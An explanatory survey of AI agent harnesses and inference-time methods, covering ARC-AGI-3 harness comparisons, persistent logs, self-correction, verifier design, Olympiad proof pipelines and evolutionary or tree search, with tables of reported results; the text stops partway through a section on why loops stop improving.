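The widely quoted scores of 62.7% and 99.9% come from the best run of each harness, and those two runs used different effort settings. When both harnesses used the same setting, the difference was 35.9 points at maximum effort and larger at every lower setting. With effort set to "none", the scores were 35.2% and 96.7%.

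The adapter still adds 61.5 points at the "none" setting. If that setting really turns private reasoning off, there is little reasoning to retain, so most of the gain would have to come from the other things the adapter carries, which include the conversation and its compacted summaries. This is only an inference, because ARC Prize didn't test the two features separately.

The adapter was cheaper in every row of the table, so extra spending can't explain the result. In the standard harness, higher effort also lowered the cost, because the model needed fewer actions to finish a game. Part of the adapter's saving could come from solving more games, which ends them sooner. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* cites an ARC Prize comparison that avoids this problem by covering only the 167 combinations of game and effort setting that both harnesses solved. On those, the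 adapter used 49% fewer tokens and was about 3.66 times as fast.

The score also depends on the model. In the standard harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, 55 points below GPT-6 Astra's best. According to ARC Prize, Astra reduced unfamiliar games to compact logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking what was happening. Better notes could explain some of the difference between the models, although Astra may also play better. TNW published and later corrected a comparison of 99.9% with 7.8%, two scores from different models in different harnesses.

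OpenAI also revised its launch post after publication. TNW reports that Fortune compared saved copies of the post and found changes to five metrics, including a hallucination rate that went from 4.2% to 2% and back. None of those changes concerned ARC-AGI-3, but the draft that journalists received before the launch gave a score of 98.6% on that test, while the published post gave 99.99%. ARC Prize's runs scored 98.6% at maximum effort and 99.9% at high effort. The difference between the harnesses is large with either of OpenAI's figures.

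Newer models show the same pattern. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to reach 100% in November. In the standard harness it scored 70.3%, according to Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026). Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% with an adapter and 49.8% without, so the effect isn't limited to OpenAI's models. Faisal doesn't list effort settings or costs, which makes these differences harder to interpret than the September ones. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 81.2% in the standard harness, more than either of the other two, so a strong model can do well from its own notes.

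Each row of the September table compares two harnesses with the same weights, games and effort setting, so the difference in score comes from the harness. ARC Prize describes the harnesses as differing in what they carry between requests, which makes stored state the most likely cause of most of the gain. The exact size of its effect is uncertain because the adapter suits the way OpenAI trains its models, and because the adapter's scores are so close to 100% that the benchmark can't measure any further benefit.

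### Testing notes against a full record

Fox and colleagues changed the stored state one piece at a time. They ran GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI's program for coding agents, on all 25 public games with at most 500 actions per game. The basic agent could read up to about 250,000 tokens per call, run code, and write notes and scripts to its own files. In the PRO-LONG version, the harness also added a log entry after every action. Each entry recorded the action number, the level, the attempt, the score, a summary of the agent's plan, the action and the resulting board.

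They ran each agent both with its own files preserved and with those files wiped after every call. The table gives the average scores with 95% confidence intervals.

| Agent | Own files kept | Own files wiped after each call |
|---|---|---|
| With the full log | 41.2% ± 3.5 | 40.7% ± 3.6 |
| Without the log | 24.0% ± 2.0 | 19.9% ± 2.1 |

The log added 17.2 points for an agent that kept its own files. Keeping those files added about 4 points without the log and had no measurable effect with it. The 4 points are a rough estimate, because each score for an agent whose files were wiped comes from only two runs. The log also helped Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Fable 5, and the gain across the three models ranged from 15.7 to 21.0 points.

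The log also freed the agent from deciding what to write down. Without the log, 59.2% of the agent's tool calls were for managing files, and about half of those were writes. With it, the share fell to 19.1%, and the agent used most of its calls to analyse data with Python.

A complete record helps only if the model can search it well. With the log and a tool that only reads files, the agent scored 23.1%, no better than the 24.0% it scored with all the tools and no log. Adding text search to the file reader raised the score to 27.2%, and adding Python raised it to 38.3%. Once the agent could also write and edit files, it had all the tools and scored 41.2%. The agent can use Python to simulate a game and search for a route, as well as to retrieve old boards. But the agent without a log had Python too, so the large gain required both the record and a way to compute with it.

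In this experiment, compaction also did little harm when the agent could still search the original history. Codex compacts the conversation into a summary once it reaches a set length, and Fox and colleagues lowered that length from 244,000 tokens to 64,000. The agent without a log got steadily worse as the limit fell. The agent with the log scored 44.3% at the lowest limit, slightly above its usual 41.2% but within the margin of error. With another model, Kimi K3, and a simpler harness, they lowered the limit from a million tokens to 100,000. The agent with the log stayed within 0.3 points of its earlier score, while the agent without one lost more than five points. They ran each of the shorter limits only once, but the pattern was the same with both models.

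Older entries in the log were also useful. The agent did worse when the harness kept only the last 25 actions instead of the full log. The difference was larger when Fox and colleagues counted the best of several runs instead of the average, which suggests that the older entries helped the agent solve games it would otherwise never solve.

The benefit of the log depended heavily on the game. In two of the shorter games, the current board largely shows how the puzzle works, and both agents did well. In another game, where the player moves two blocks through a maze at once, the agent with the log scored 100% in all five runs, while the agent without it averaged 34.2%. The agent with the log used it to write a simulator of the game and then searched for routes of more than 50 moves.

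The model wrote a simulator without being told to. WorldModeler, another harness, gives the model about 600 lines of instructions to write one, along with helper scripts and two additional agents. It scored 45.1% with GPT-5.5, 3.9 points more than the log alone, but used 5.8 times as many tokens, weighted by price. The score comes from a single run of each game, and results vary a good deal between runs, so the 3.9-point difference may be partly chance.

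### Memory that outlasts a task

The official ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard requires independent runs with no information shared between games, so the ARC-AGI-3 comparisons don't test whether lessons carry over from one task to another. Fox and colleagues studied longer memory in NetHack, a dungeon game in which death is permanent and a single run can take more than 10,000 actions. They gave each agent a "lifetime" of five consecutive games. In later games the agent still had access to the log from earlier ones, but the model's weights never changed.

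The score is the estimated chance that a human who had reached the same deepest dungeon level and highest experience level as the player would go on to win. Fox and colleagues averaged the best scores from each lifetime.

| Model | Lifetimes | Best of five games, with log | Best of five games, without log |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 10 | 24.5% | 13.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 15 | 11.3% | 5.1% |

Both agents had five attempts, so the number of attempts can't explain the gap. In the first game, when there was no history from earlier games, the log gave only a modest advantage. With GPT-5.6 the advantage then grew steadily, and with Kimi most of it appeared in the fourth and fifth games. That timing suggests the agents learned from earlier deaths. Some of the final difference must also come from the help the log gives within a single game. Wiping the log after each death would measure that part.

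The five games in a lifetime also shared one random seed, the number NetHack uses to generate its dungeon. An agent could therefore benefit from remembering where things were in that dungeon, without learning anything that would help it in another. Giving each game a new seed would show how much of the gain comes from lessons that transfer.

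## What critics, verifiers and adversaries add

A loop that stores its earlier attempts still needs a way to tell which of them were right. In the ARC-AGI-3 games, finishing a level shows that an attempt succeeded. A mathematical proof gives no such signal, and a software patch gives only a partial one until the final tests run. Many loops therefore use a language model to judge the work, often the same model that produced it. This judge can request needless revisions to good answers and accept bad ones.

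### A model that checks its own answers

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, tested the simplest kind of self-correction. The model answered a question, reviewed its answer, and answered again with the review in the prompt. They ran up to two rounds of this with no outside information. In a separate test, the harness compared each answer with the correct one and stopped the loop as soon as they matched. The table shows accuracy in percent on GSM8K and on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test.

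| Model and test | First answer | One round | Two rounds | Stopped when correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 | 85.5 |
| Llama-2 70B, GSM8K | 62.0 | 43.5 | 36.5 | not tested |

Without outside information, every model scored lower at the end than at the start on both tests. GPT-3.5 kept its first answer to about three quarters of the GSM8K questions. When it changed an answer, it more often replaced a right one with a wrong one than the reverse. Huang and colleagues concluded that these models couldn't reliably judge their own reasoning.

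The last column explains some of the gains in earlier work. Reflexion used the correct answers to decide when to stop, so its loop could not replace a right answer with a wrong one. On a multiple-choice question, learning that an answer is wrong also removes one option. In one of Self-Refine's writing tasks, the review prompt contained instructions that the first prompt lacked. When Huang and colleagues put the full instructions in the first prompt, a single answer scored 81.8 and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1.

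The result holds for 2023 models and a single review per round. In *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) report a loop in which a model does improve by checking its own work. They used three versions of Nemotron 3 Ultra, NVIDIA's open model: the general release, one fine-tuned on proofs and checks of proofs, and one trained by reinforcement learning to write proofs. Each version worked alone on 30 Olympiad-level problems. It wrote 128 proofs per problem, checked each up to 64 times in separate calls, and revised the 32 best in each of up to seven further rounds. The loop accepted a proof only if at least 60 checks produced usable scores and every usable score was full marks. A jury of three models from other companies then scored the accepted proofs out of 7.

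With the general release, the loop had accepted proofs for 5 problems after the first round, which earned 34 points from the jury. After eight rounds it had accepted proofs for 23, which earned 145. More attempts alone could explain part of the rise, but probably not most of it. With the reinforcement-learning version, a second round of 128 revisions raised the number of accepted problems from 7 to 12. In a separate test, doubling that version's independent attempts from 128 to 256 raised the number only from 13 to 14. The two tests used different prompts and acceptance rules, so the comparison is rough.

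This loop uses a different model from the 2023 experiments, and it also combines dozens of separate checks into each verdict and adds revisions to the pool of proofs without replacing the originals. A bad revision therefore wastes only the tokens spent on it. Training probably helped too, since more than half of the fine-tuned version's 414,890 training examples were checks of proofs.

### The accuracy at which checking starts to hurt

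Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, derives a simple condition for when a round of revision helps. The proof concerns agents that exchange answers, but the same algebra applies to one model that revises its own. Let p be the share of answers that are right before the round. Suppose the round repairs a wrong answer with probability a and spoils a right one with probability b. The share of right answers afterwards is

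p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a,

so accuracy changes by

(1 − p)a − pb.

The change is zero at

p* = a / (a + b).

A round raises accuracy if p is below p* and lowers it if p is above. With a = 0.3 and b = 0.1, p* is 0.75. A model that starts at 0.6 gains 0.4 × 0.3 − 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06, or 6 percentage points. With the same reviewer, a model that starts at 0.9 loses 6 points, because 0.1 × 0.3 − 0.9 × 0.1 = −0.06.

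If a and b stay constant, each further round multiplies the distance from p* by 1 − a − b, here 0.6. The first model's accuracy rises from 0.60 to 0.66 and then 0.696, while the second's falls from 0.90 to 0.84 and then 0.804. Both approach 0.75, so the starting accuracy makes no difference in the long run.

The condition for a gain can also be written as a/b > p/(1 − p). GPT-4 began at 95.5% on GSM8K, or about 21 right answers for every wrong one, so to gain from a round it had to repair wrong answers at more than 21 times the rate at which it spoiled right ones. A model that starts at 50% only needs the repair rate to be higher than the spoiling rate. Self-correction therefore looks worst on tests where the model already gets almost every answer right.

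In practice, a and b change from round to round. The easiest repairs happen first, so a tends to fall, and the formula predicts accuracy after the next round better than it predicts final accuracy.

An external verifier changes the balance. Suppose the harness checks every proposed change and keeps the old answer when the verifier rejects the new one. Let s be the share of repairs that the verifier accepts and f the share of spoiled answers that it accepts. The effective rates become as and bf, and the threshold becomes

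p* = as / (as + bf).

As f approaches zero, p* approaches 1. If the same model has a verifier that accepts 90% of repairs and 5% of spoiled answers, p* is 0.27 / 0.275, or about 0.98, and the model that started at 0.9 gains 2.25 points instead of losing 6. With the same acceptance rate for repairs, it would gain at any f below 0.3, so even a mediocre verifier can turn a harmful round into a useful one. Using the correct answer to decide when to stop the loop, as in the last column of the 2023 results, is equivalent to setting f to zero.

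A threshold of 1 doesn't mean accuracy will reach 100%. If the model never finds the right answer to some problem, a is zero for that problem and no verifier can help. The value of f also depends on what does the checking. A model that wrote a faulty step because it looked sound may well accept that step when it reviews the answer.

### An Olympiad pipeline built around a bug report

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) sets six problems, worth 7 points each, that require full proofs. *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (Huang and Yang, 2025) presents a loop for these problems in which one model is used for every role. The loop uses only natural language, with no code, web search or proof checker.

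1. Solve. The prompt asks for a rigorous proof. If the model can't finish one, it should present only the partial results that it can prove.
2. Improve. The model reviews its draft and continues the work. This mostly provides more room to think: Gemini 2.5 Pro can use at most 32,768 reasoning tokens per call and almost always used them all in the first step.
3. Verify. A new call goes through the proof step by step and writes a bug report. Its instructions forbid it to repair anything.
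4. Review the report. This optional call deletes complaints that turn out to be mistaken.
5. Revise. The model rewrites the proof using the report, or words a step more clearly where it disagrees with a complaint. The loop then returns to step 3.
6. Accept or reject. The harness accepts a proof only if it passes five separate checks, and gives up if serious faults keep coming back.

The bug report distinguishes critical errors from justification gaps. A critical error breaks the proof's logic, for example by inferring A − C > B − D from A > B and C > D. The verifier skips everything that relies on the error but still checks the independent parts of the proof. A justification gap is a step that may be true but lacks a sufficient argument, such as swapping a limit and an integral without showing that the swap is allowed. The verifier assumes that such a step holds and continues. One report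 can therefore cover the whole proof and indicate whether the reviser should abandon an idea or only argue it better.

Step 4 lowers b in the threshold because it makes the model less likely to "fix" something that was right, and the five checks lower f. Huang and Yang observed that their verifier seldom missed critical errors, but they didn't measure how often it did.

| Base model | Best of 32 attempts | Pipeline |
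|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.6% | 5 of 6 problems |
| Grok-4 | 21.4% | 5 of 6 problems |
| GPT-5 | 38.1% | 5 of 6 problems |

The baseline comes from MathArena, an independent evaluation project. Each model wrote 32 solutions and picked the most promising one, which human judges then graded. A deployed system can use this form of best-of-k. Huang and Yang report their own result as about 85.7%, which would match 36 of the 42 points but not five of the six problems (83.3%).

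*Escaping the Cognitive Well* (Dang, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports that a hard problem may need up to 100 runs of the pipeline with about 20 rounds each, or thousands of model calls, while the baseline had 32 attempts. The comparison shows that the models could produce these proofs, but because the budgets were so unequal, it does not show that bug reports were a better use of the calls than more independent attempts. All three models failed on Problem 6. Gemini's attempt relied on a false claim about where a tile could lie, and revision did not remove it.

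Two tests on other problems gave conflicting results. MathArena ran the public code with Gemini 2.5 Pro on a 2025 competition for university students, and the pipeline scored 94.5%, compared with 57.7% for the model alone. But on the advanced part of IMO-ProofBench, a set of 30 harder problems, expert graders gave the pipeline only 24%.

Google DeepMind's agent Aletheia applies the same three roles, generator, verifier and reviser, to research mathematics. It works in natural language and uses tools heavily. Feng, Trinh and colleagues ran it on 700 open problems from a database of conjectures by Paul Erdős, and it solved four autonomously (*Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, 2026). It also produced a paper in arithmetic geometry without human intervention. According to *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026), Aletheia solved six of the ten problems in FirstProof,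 a set of research problems whose solutions mathematicians had not yet released.

These results show that the design can work on problems that have no answer key, but not how much the verifier contributed. All three parts run on Gemini Deep Think, which *Agent Solves Stubborn Math Problems* describes as already generating several chains of reasoning in parallel and combining them. Four solutions in 700 is also a low yield. At that rate, if the verifier accepted even a small share of wrong proofs, people would have to sort through more wrong proofs than right ones.

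### Choosing among eight patches

*Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* studies a committee that only selects among candidates, whereas Aletheia and the Olympiad pipeline revise their answers. At each step the model proposes k candidates. Critics examine each candidate m times, and a single rejection eliminates it. A comparator then votes r times on every pair of remaining candidates, and the candidate that wins the most pairings goes forward.

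If a task takes many steps, the committee needs a signal about each step as well as about the finished answer. The paper expresses this as a local soundness condition. A step is sound if a correct solution is still reachable afterwards and the step lowers a count that measures the distance to that solution. In software repair, a sound edit makes progress and leaves a way to pass the hidden tests, even if the code doesn't pass them yet. If every chosen step is sound, the search reaches a correct answer within L steps, where L is the starting value of the count.

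The guarantee requires three things to hold at every step:

- each proposal is sound with probability at least α;
- the critic never rejects a sound step and rejects an unsound one with probability at least β;
- the comparator prefers a sound step to an unsound one with probability at least 1/2 + σ.

If repeated calls also err independently, the chance of a wrong choice at one step is at most

(1 − α)^k + k² × (1 − β)^m × e^(−2rσ²),

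and the chance of failure over the whole task is at most L times that. The first term is the chance that nobody proposes a sound step, and more proposals reduce it. The second is the chance that the committee picks a wrong one, and more judging reduces it. A type checker or a test can serve as the critic if it gives information about unfinished work.

A comparator only slightly better than chance is enough in principle, but it needs many votes. With eight candidates, σ = 0.1 and no critics, the formula gives about 440 votes per pair to bring the second term below 1%. The bound is conservative, so fewer votes may be enough. But if the judge makes the same mistake every time, the votes are not independent, and adding more will not correct it.

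The main experiment used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues with hidden tests to check each patch. GPT-5.4 nano, a small model, solved 67.0% of the tasks in a single attempt. With eight independent attempts, at least one patch was correct for 79.0% of the tasks, which is the most any selector could reach. The committee reached 76.4%, or 78% of the possible gain over a single attempt. Of the tasks it missed, 89% had no correct patch among the eight, so a better selector would have added little. Sixteen attempts raised the limit only to 79.2%.

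This experiment tests only part of the theory. The committee chose once among finished patches, so the result provides no evidence on whether a committee can recognise sound steps midway through a task.

The same paper shows that the judge's performance depends on the information it has. Giving the comparator access to the code repository raised σ from 0.04 to 0.09 and the share of solved tasks from 67.0% to 69.6% on a fixed set of patches from another model, Qwen3.6-27B. In other cases, a simple rule beat the learned judge, or the judge made selection worse than taking a single attempt. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) reports a smaller gain on the same benchmark. Its verifier chose among three patches from three different models. The models averaged 76.1%, and the verifier reached 78.2% of a possible 84.4%, which is about a quarter of the available gain. It scored only 1.4 points higher than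 the best of the three models alone.

SWE-bench Verified is no longer a reliable test of recent models. *ORACLE-SWE* (2026) describes it as saturated and considers results from the older GPT-4o more trustworthy, because newer models show more contamination, meaning that the tasks may have been in their training data. The committee's gain over a single attempt is more reliable than either score, because both scores come from the same model. Contamination could still inflate the gain if training on a fix also makes the model better at picking it out when judging. The committee also scored 71.2% on the harder problems of the MATH benchmark, against 48.8% for a single attempt and a limit of 75.0%. Its gain on hard formal-proof problems was smaller, from 19.5% to 25.0%, and not statistically significant.

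### How wrong answers get through

The earlier example of a verifier that accepts 5% of wrong answers is one case of a general formula. Again let s be the share of correct answers that a verifier accepts and f the share of wrong ones. The odds that an accepted answer is correct are

p / (1 − p) × s / f,

so the ratio s/f measures how much an acceptance is worth. Moshkov and colleagues measured both rates in September 2026 on 300 proofs from their own search, using the jury's verdict as the truth.

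| Verifier and rule | Wrong proofs accepted (f) | Correct proofs accepted (s) | s/f |
|---|---|---|---|
| General release, all 8 checks | 31.6% | 77.2% | 2.4 |
| Fine-tuned version, all 8 checks | 4.5% | 30.9% | 6.9 |
| Fine-tuned and RL versions, all 16 checks | 1.1% | 18.7% | 17 |
| The same two, at least 14 of 16 | 17.0% | 40.6% | 2.4 |
| The same two, at least 12 of 16 | 25.4% | 69.1% | 2.7 |

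If one proof in ten is correct, an accepted proof is right about 65% of the time under the strict rule of 16 out of 16, and about 23% of the time under the rule of 12 out of 16. The strict rule's false-acceptance rate of 1.1% has a 95% interval from 0 to 2.7%, and the sample contains an unusually large share of difficult, high-scoring proofs. Still, relaxing the rule to 12 out of 16 multiplied the false acceptances by about 15 and only doubled the correct ones.

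The strict rule rejects four out of five correct proofs. This would be unreasonable in an exam but makes sense in a search loop, where accepting a wrong proof ends the search. After a false rejection, the search runs another round, and the rejected proof usually stays near the top of the pool, where the model can revise it or the harness can submit it if nothing better appears.

More checks help only when they fail on different proofs. The general release accepted almost a third of the wrong proofs even with eight checks. If its errors were independent, eight checks would catch nearly every wrong proof that a single check had a fair chance of catching. The fine-tuned version alone accepted eight wrong proofs, and adding the RL version removed six of those because the two versions missed different errors. All 24 checks by the three versions gave full marks to one proof that relied on a false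 symmetry and earned no points from the jury.

At the 2026 IMO, the full system scored 30 points, one above the gold threshold. Its own verifiers had estimated about 32, and the outside jury also gave about 32 when it graded the proofs later. The difference came entirely from two problems on which official graders gave one point each. Models from four companies overrated the same proofs, so the false acceptance rates in the table, which rely on that jury, may be too low.

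The design of the verifier can matter more than the model behind it. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (October 2026) compares five designs on GPT-5.6 Sol, with accuracy ranging from 53% to 97%. The best design still reached 95% with GPT-5.6 Luna, and the total cost fell from $297.69 to $7.80.

A loop demands more of a verifier than a fixed test does, because it keeps revising an answer until the verifier accepts it. The revisions remove only the errors that the verifier can detect. Dang and colleagues call the result a cognitive well, where the loop settles on a wrong solution that both the solver and the verifier rate as basically correct.

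Their main example is the Olympiad pipeline of Huang and Yang. In an earlier evaluation that they cite, the pipeline's verifier passed its solutions to 28 of the 30 advanced IMO-ProofBench problems five times in a row, and most of those solutions were completely wrong. When Dang and colleagues ran the pipeline themselves and graded the results automatically, they found only one false pass, so it is unclear how common the problem is. In that one case, the solution stated that it was incomplete and that the last step remained unproved. The solver is prompted to give partial results when it can't find a full proof, while the verifier is prompted to check whether each step is justified, so an honest partial proof can pass even though the user wants a complete one.

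Long refinement doesn't always produce such failures. In the single-model experiment with Nemotron, the fine-tuned version revised proofs for up to eight rounds against its own critiques, and the jury gave full marks to all 21 proofs it accepted. The general release, a more lenient verifier, lost 16 of 161 points on the 23 proofs it accepted. A strict enough verifier can apparently avoid accepting flawed proofs even after this much revision.

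Dang and colleagues added an adversary to attack the weak points of a proof. Their system extracts the unproved claims on which a promising proof depends and states each one as a separate problem. Fresh model calls, which are not given the original proof, then try to prove both the claim and its negation. A proved claim fills a gap, and a proved negation is a reason to abandon the idea. The system stores both as lemmas for later attempts, but one solver in each round starts without them to keep the attempts varied.

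An ablation removed this stage and let the ordinary loop of solving and grading use up to 2.1 million tokens per problem, the most the full system had needed on any problem. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 34.3% on the 30 advanced problems without the stage and 55% with it, so extra compute can't explain the gain. The experiment doesn't separate the value of refuting false claims from that of proving true ones, so the adversary's share of the gain is unknown.

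The same system also solved more problems with a strict grader than with a variant that agreed more often with human marks. On 1,000 human-marked solutions, the strict grader placed 28.1% in the right grade band and wrongly failed 26.1% of the good ones. The variant, which could also read three earlier attempts at the problem, placed 49.8% correctly and wrongly failed 8.8% of the good ones. But it passed 26.9% of the bad solutions, against 17.2% for the strict grader.

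## How the next attempt is chosen, and why loops stop improving

Once a loop has scored or criticised its candidates, the harness has to decide what the next model call will work on. Three rules cover most designs:

- Refinement gives the model one earlier answer, usually the latest or the best, and asks for a better version.
- Tree search keeps many partial solutions and extends the most promising one, so it can go back to a branch that it left earlier.
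- Population search keeps a pool of complete answers and shows the model several at once, so that the model can combine their good parts.

Refinement needs the shortest prompts, but a mistake in the single answer it revises can carry over into every later version. Tree and population search keep alternatives available but require longer prompts or extra calls to rate the branches.

### Recombining a population

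Recursive Self-Aggregation, the method of Venkatraman and colleagues, is a population search without scores. Its settings are the population size N, the subset size K and the number of populations T.

1. Ask the model the question N times, independently, to get the first population.
2. For each place in the next population, pick K different answers at random from the current one.
3. Give the model the question and those K answers, and ask for one improved answer.
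4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are T populations, then return a random member of the last.

This takes N × T answers, or 160 with the main settings of N = 16, K = 4 and T = 10. Nothing in the loop marks an answer as right or wrong, so the model has to recognise good steps by itself. It can take a correct step from an attempt whose final answer is wrong. In one example, the model made four attempts to add up the divisors of 9! that end in 1. Only one attempt included the fact that no even number can end in 1, and the model used that fact in the combined answer to cut the list of candidates to ten.

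Some simple arithmetic shows why K matters. Suppose one of the N answers is right, and the model gives the right answer with probability q whenever its K examples include a right one. Each subset includes that answer with probability K/N, so the expected number of right answers in the next population is

N × (K/N) × q = Kq.

With K = 1 this can't exceed 1, so a right answer can at best keep its share of the population. With K = 4 a right answer spreads whenever q is above 1/4. The calculation ignores right answers that the model finds by repairing wrong ones, but it fits the experiments, where the largest gain came from raising K from 1 to 2. Gains were small beyond K = 3, possibly because the model can't make good use of very long prompts. N doesn't appear in the result, so a right answer needs more rounds to spread through a larger population, as it did in the experiments.

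The main comparison used Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model. AIME and HMMT are math contests with 30 problems each, LiveCodeBench tests programming, and SuperGPQA has graduate-level multiple-choice questions. Scores are percentages.

| Method | Answers written | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 | LiveCodeBench | SuperGPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 1 | 43.9 | 27.2 | 49.6 | 41.9 |
| Samples filtered by the model's own checks | 160 | 48.2 | 32.8 | 50.9 | 46.2 |
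| Self-refinement | about 10 | 53.3 | 39.2 | 51.4 | 43.5 |
| Four answers, combined once | 5 | 56.5 | 36.2 | 51.9 | 45.9 |
| Majority vote | 160 | 68.3 | 35.0 | not tested | 48.2 |
| Recursive Self-Aggregation | 160 | 73.2 | 47.6 | 56.7 | 47.4 |

Majority vote is the fairest baseline because it uses the same number of answers. The 4.9-point lead over it on AIME amounts to about one and a half problems, while the 12.6-point lead on HMMT is much harder to attribute to chance. Majority vote did slightly better on SuperGPQA. However, the budgets match only in the number of answers. Each answer can be up to 8,192 tokens long, so a call after the first population may have to read about 33,000 tokens of earlier work, while each majority-vote call reads only the question.

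The method also helps a stronger model. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of grid puzzles that came before the games of ARC-AGI-3, it raised Gemini 3 Flash's score from 37.8% to 59.3%.

Accuracy rose with almost every round up to the tenth, with the clear exception of a set of pattern puzzles, where it fell after the fifth. But coverage, the share of populations with at least one right answer, hardly changed between rounds on the mathematics problems and fell by 6 to 8 points on LiveCodeBench. The population's average accuracy rose towards that share, which limited any further gains. The later rounds therefore improved accuracy mostly by spreading right answers that the first population already contained, and added little coverage.

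### Searching a tree

Zhu, Tang and Yue (2026), in *SYMPHONY*, describe a tree search that draws on a pool of different language models. Each node of the tree is a situation reached after some sequence of actions, such as a search query followed by opening a page. The system uses Monte Carlo tree search, which repeats four steps:

1. Selection. The harness walks down from the root, preferring branches with high average rewards or few visits.
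2. Expansion. At the end of that path, models from the pool propose up to four next actions.
3. Evaluation. A model rates the new node and states its confidence in the rating.
4. Backpropagation. The harness adds the reward to the averages of all the nodes on the path, which changes the next selection.

When a path fails, one model writes a note on what went wrong, and the note appears in later prompts to every model in the pool. Each model keeps only a fixed number of notes and drops the oldest first.

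The harness also has to choose a model for each call. It picks the one with the highest value of

average reward + α × √(ln(total calls) / (calls to this model + 1)).

The second term is larger for models that the harness has seldom tried. For example, with α = 1 and two models, the one with an average reward of 0.6 after 30 calls has a value of about 0.94, and the one with an average of 0.5 after 5 calls has a value of about 1.27. The second model gets the next call despite its lower average.

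The reward for a node is Z × (1 − E), where Z is the model's rating from 0 to 1 and E is the entropy of its stated confidence C:

E = −C ln C − (1 − C) ln(1 − C).

A confidence of 0.5 cuts the rating to about 31% of its value. But the formula is symmetric around 0.5, so it reduces a rating with a confidence of 0.05 no more than one with a confidence of 0.95. Both keep about 80% of their value.

On HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from several Wikipedia articles, a pool of three small open models answered 59% correctly with about 16 nodes per question. LATS, an earlier tree search with a single model, reached 61% with about 67 nodes. The two systems use different models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the search rule. The search also received immediate feedback on whether an answer was right, which wouldn't be available in deployment. The ablations are more informative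 and show that persistent state mattered more here than either formula. Removing the shared notes lowered the score from 59% to 45%, while removing either the rule for choosing models or the confidence discount lowered it to 51%.

### Evolving programs, and simpler rivals

Evolutionary program search applies the population idea to code that a harness can run and score. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve is the best-known example. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) describes AlphaEvolve as a system that keeps a population of programs, has language models propose changes, scores the results and feeds the best programs into later rounds.

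OpenEvolve, an open-source version, divides the population into separate groups called islands. According to *AgenticEvolve* (2026), in each iteration it takes a parent and several reference programs from one island and prompts the model once to change the parent. *TurboEvolve* (2026) notes that getting only one program per request wastes the whole prompt and test run if that program is invalid or redundant.

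*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) tested whether this machinery is worth having by comparing two baselines with ShinkaEvolve, an open-source evolutionary system. The first baseline asked the model for programs from scratch and kept the best. The second also showed the model earlier programs that had run without errors, chosen at random regardless of score. Each method had $20 per problem on nine mathematical problems from the AlphaEvolve paper.

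Repeated sampling from scratch matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and the second baseline did so on six. Compared with AlphaEvolve's published scores, repeated sampling matched or beat them on two problems and the second baseline on four. This wasn't an equal-budget comparison, because AlphaEvolve is closed and its budget is unknown, though probably much larger. AlphaEvolve also kept a large lead on one problem, which asks for as many vectors as possible that satisfy a geometric condition in 11 dimensions. It found 593, while both baselines stopped at 438. *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (2026) objects that the baselines never match AlphaEvolve, but the published table contradicts this if the claim covers all nine problems.

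How people set up a problem mattered more than the search method. For one inequality, where lower is better, AlphaEvolve and all the tested methods had improved the best known bound only from 0.3523 to 0.3521. After Gideoni and colleagues reformulated the problem, ShinkaEvolve and both baselines reached 0.3482 with the same $20 budget.

*Is Evolution Worth Its Tokens?* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports a stricter test that counts every token. Each search gets 600,000 tokens of Claude Sonnet 4.6 per problem, or about four dollars. The 40 problems come from programming contests in which no exact solution is known and better programs earn more points. Each search can use results from five public cases, and hidden cases decide the final score. The table includes the paper's own version of ShinkaEvolve and a new method, FlashEvolve, which starts later attempts from the best program so far.

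| Search | Programs tested per problem | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Independent programs, best one kept | 96 | 1426 |
| ShinkaEvolve | 27 | 1402 |
| AIDE, a greedy tree search | 47 | 1429 |
| One long chain of refinement | 36 | 1458 |
| Refinement, starting afresh every six turns | 54 | 1560 |
| FlashEvolve | 41 | 1542 |

Repeated sampling and evolution scored about the same, but short refinement attempts beat them by 133 and 158 points. Repeated sampling tests the most programs but repairs none. ShinkaEvolve revises programs, but archived programs fill almost half of each prompt, so it can test only a few. It also gains less from each program it tests. With twice the tokens, it still scored 108 points below FlashEvolve.

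Refinement works well partly because the model gets detailed feedback. When the model saw each test case's result and the error messages, it fully repaired a partly failing program on the next turn 52% of the time, compared with 36% without this feedback. However, the final scores did not clearly differ.

Evolution does win some matched comparisons. In *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026), a study of control programs for mobile networks, each method could propose 64 programs. Evolution kept improving, while prompting alone gained little after the first samples. However, the budget doesn't count prompt length, and the experiment has no refinement baseline, so it is better evidence that feedback helps than that an archive does.

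### Why loops stop improving

Loops without external tests often stop finding anything new within a few rounds. Rance and colleagues attribute this to attractors, the sets of answers that a loop is unlikely to leave. Their formal definition has three conditions:

- from any state in the set, the chance that the next state lies outside it is below 10%;
- the loop enters the set with a probability above 90% from a wider group of states around it;
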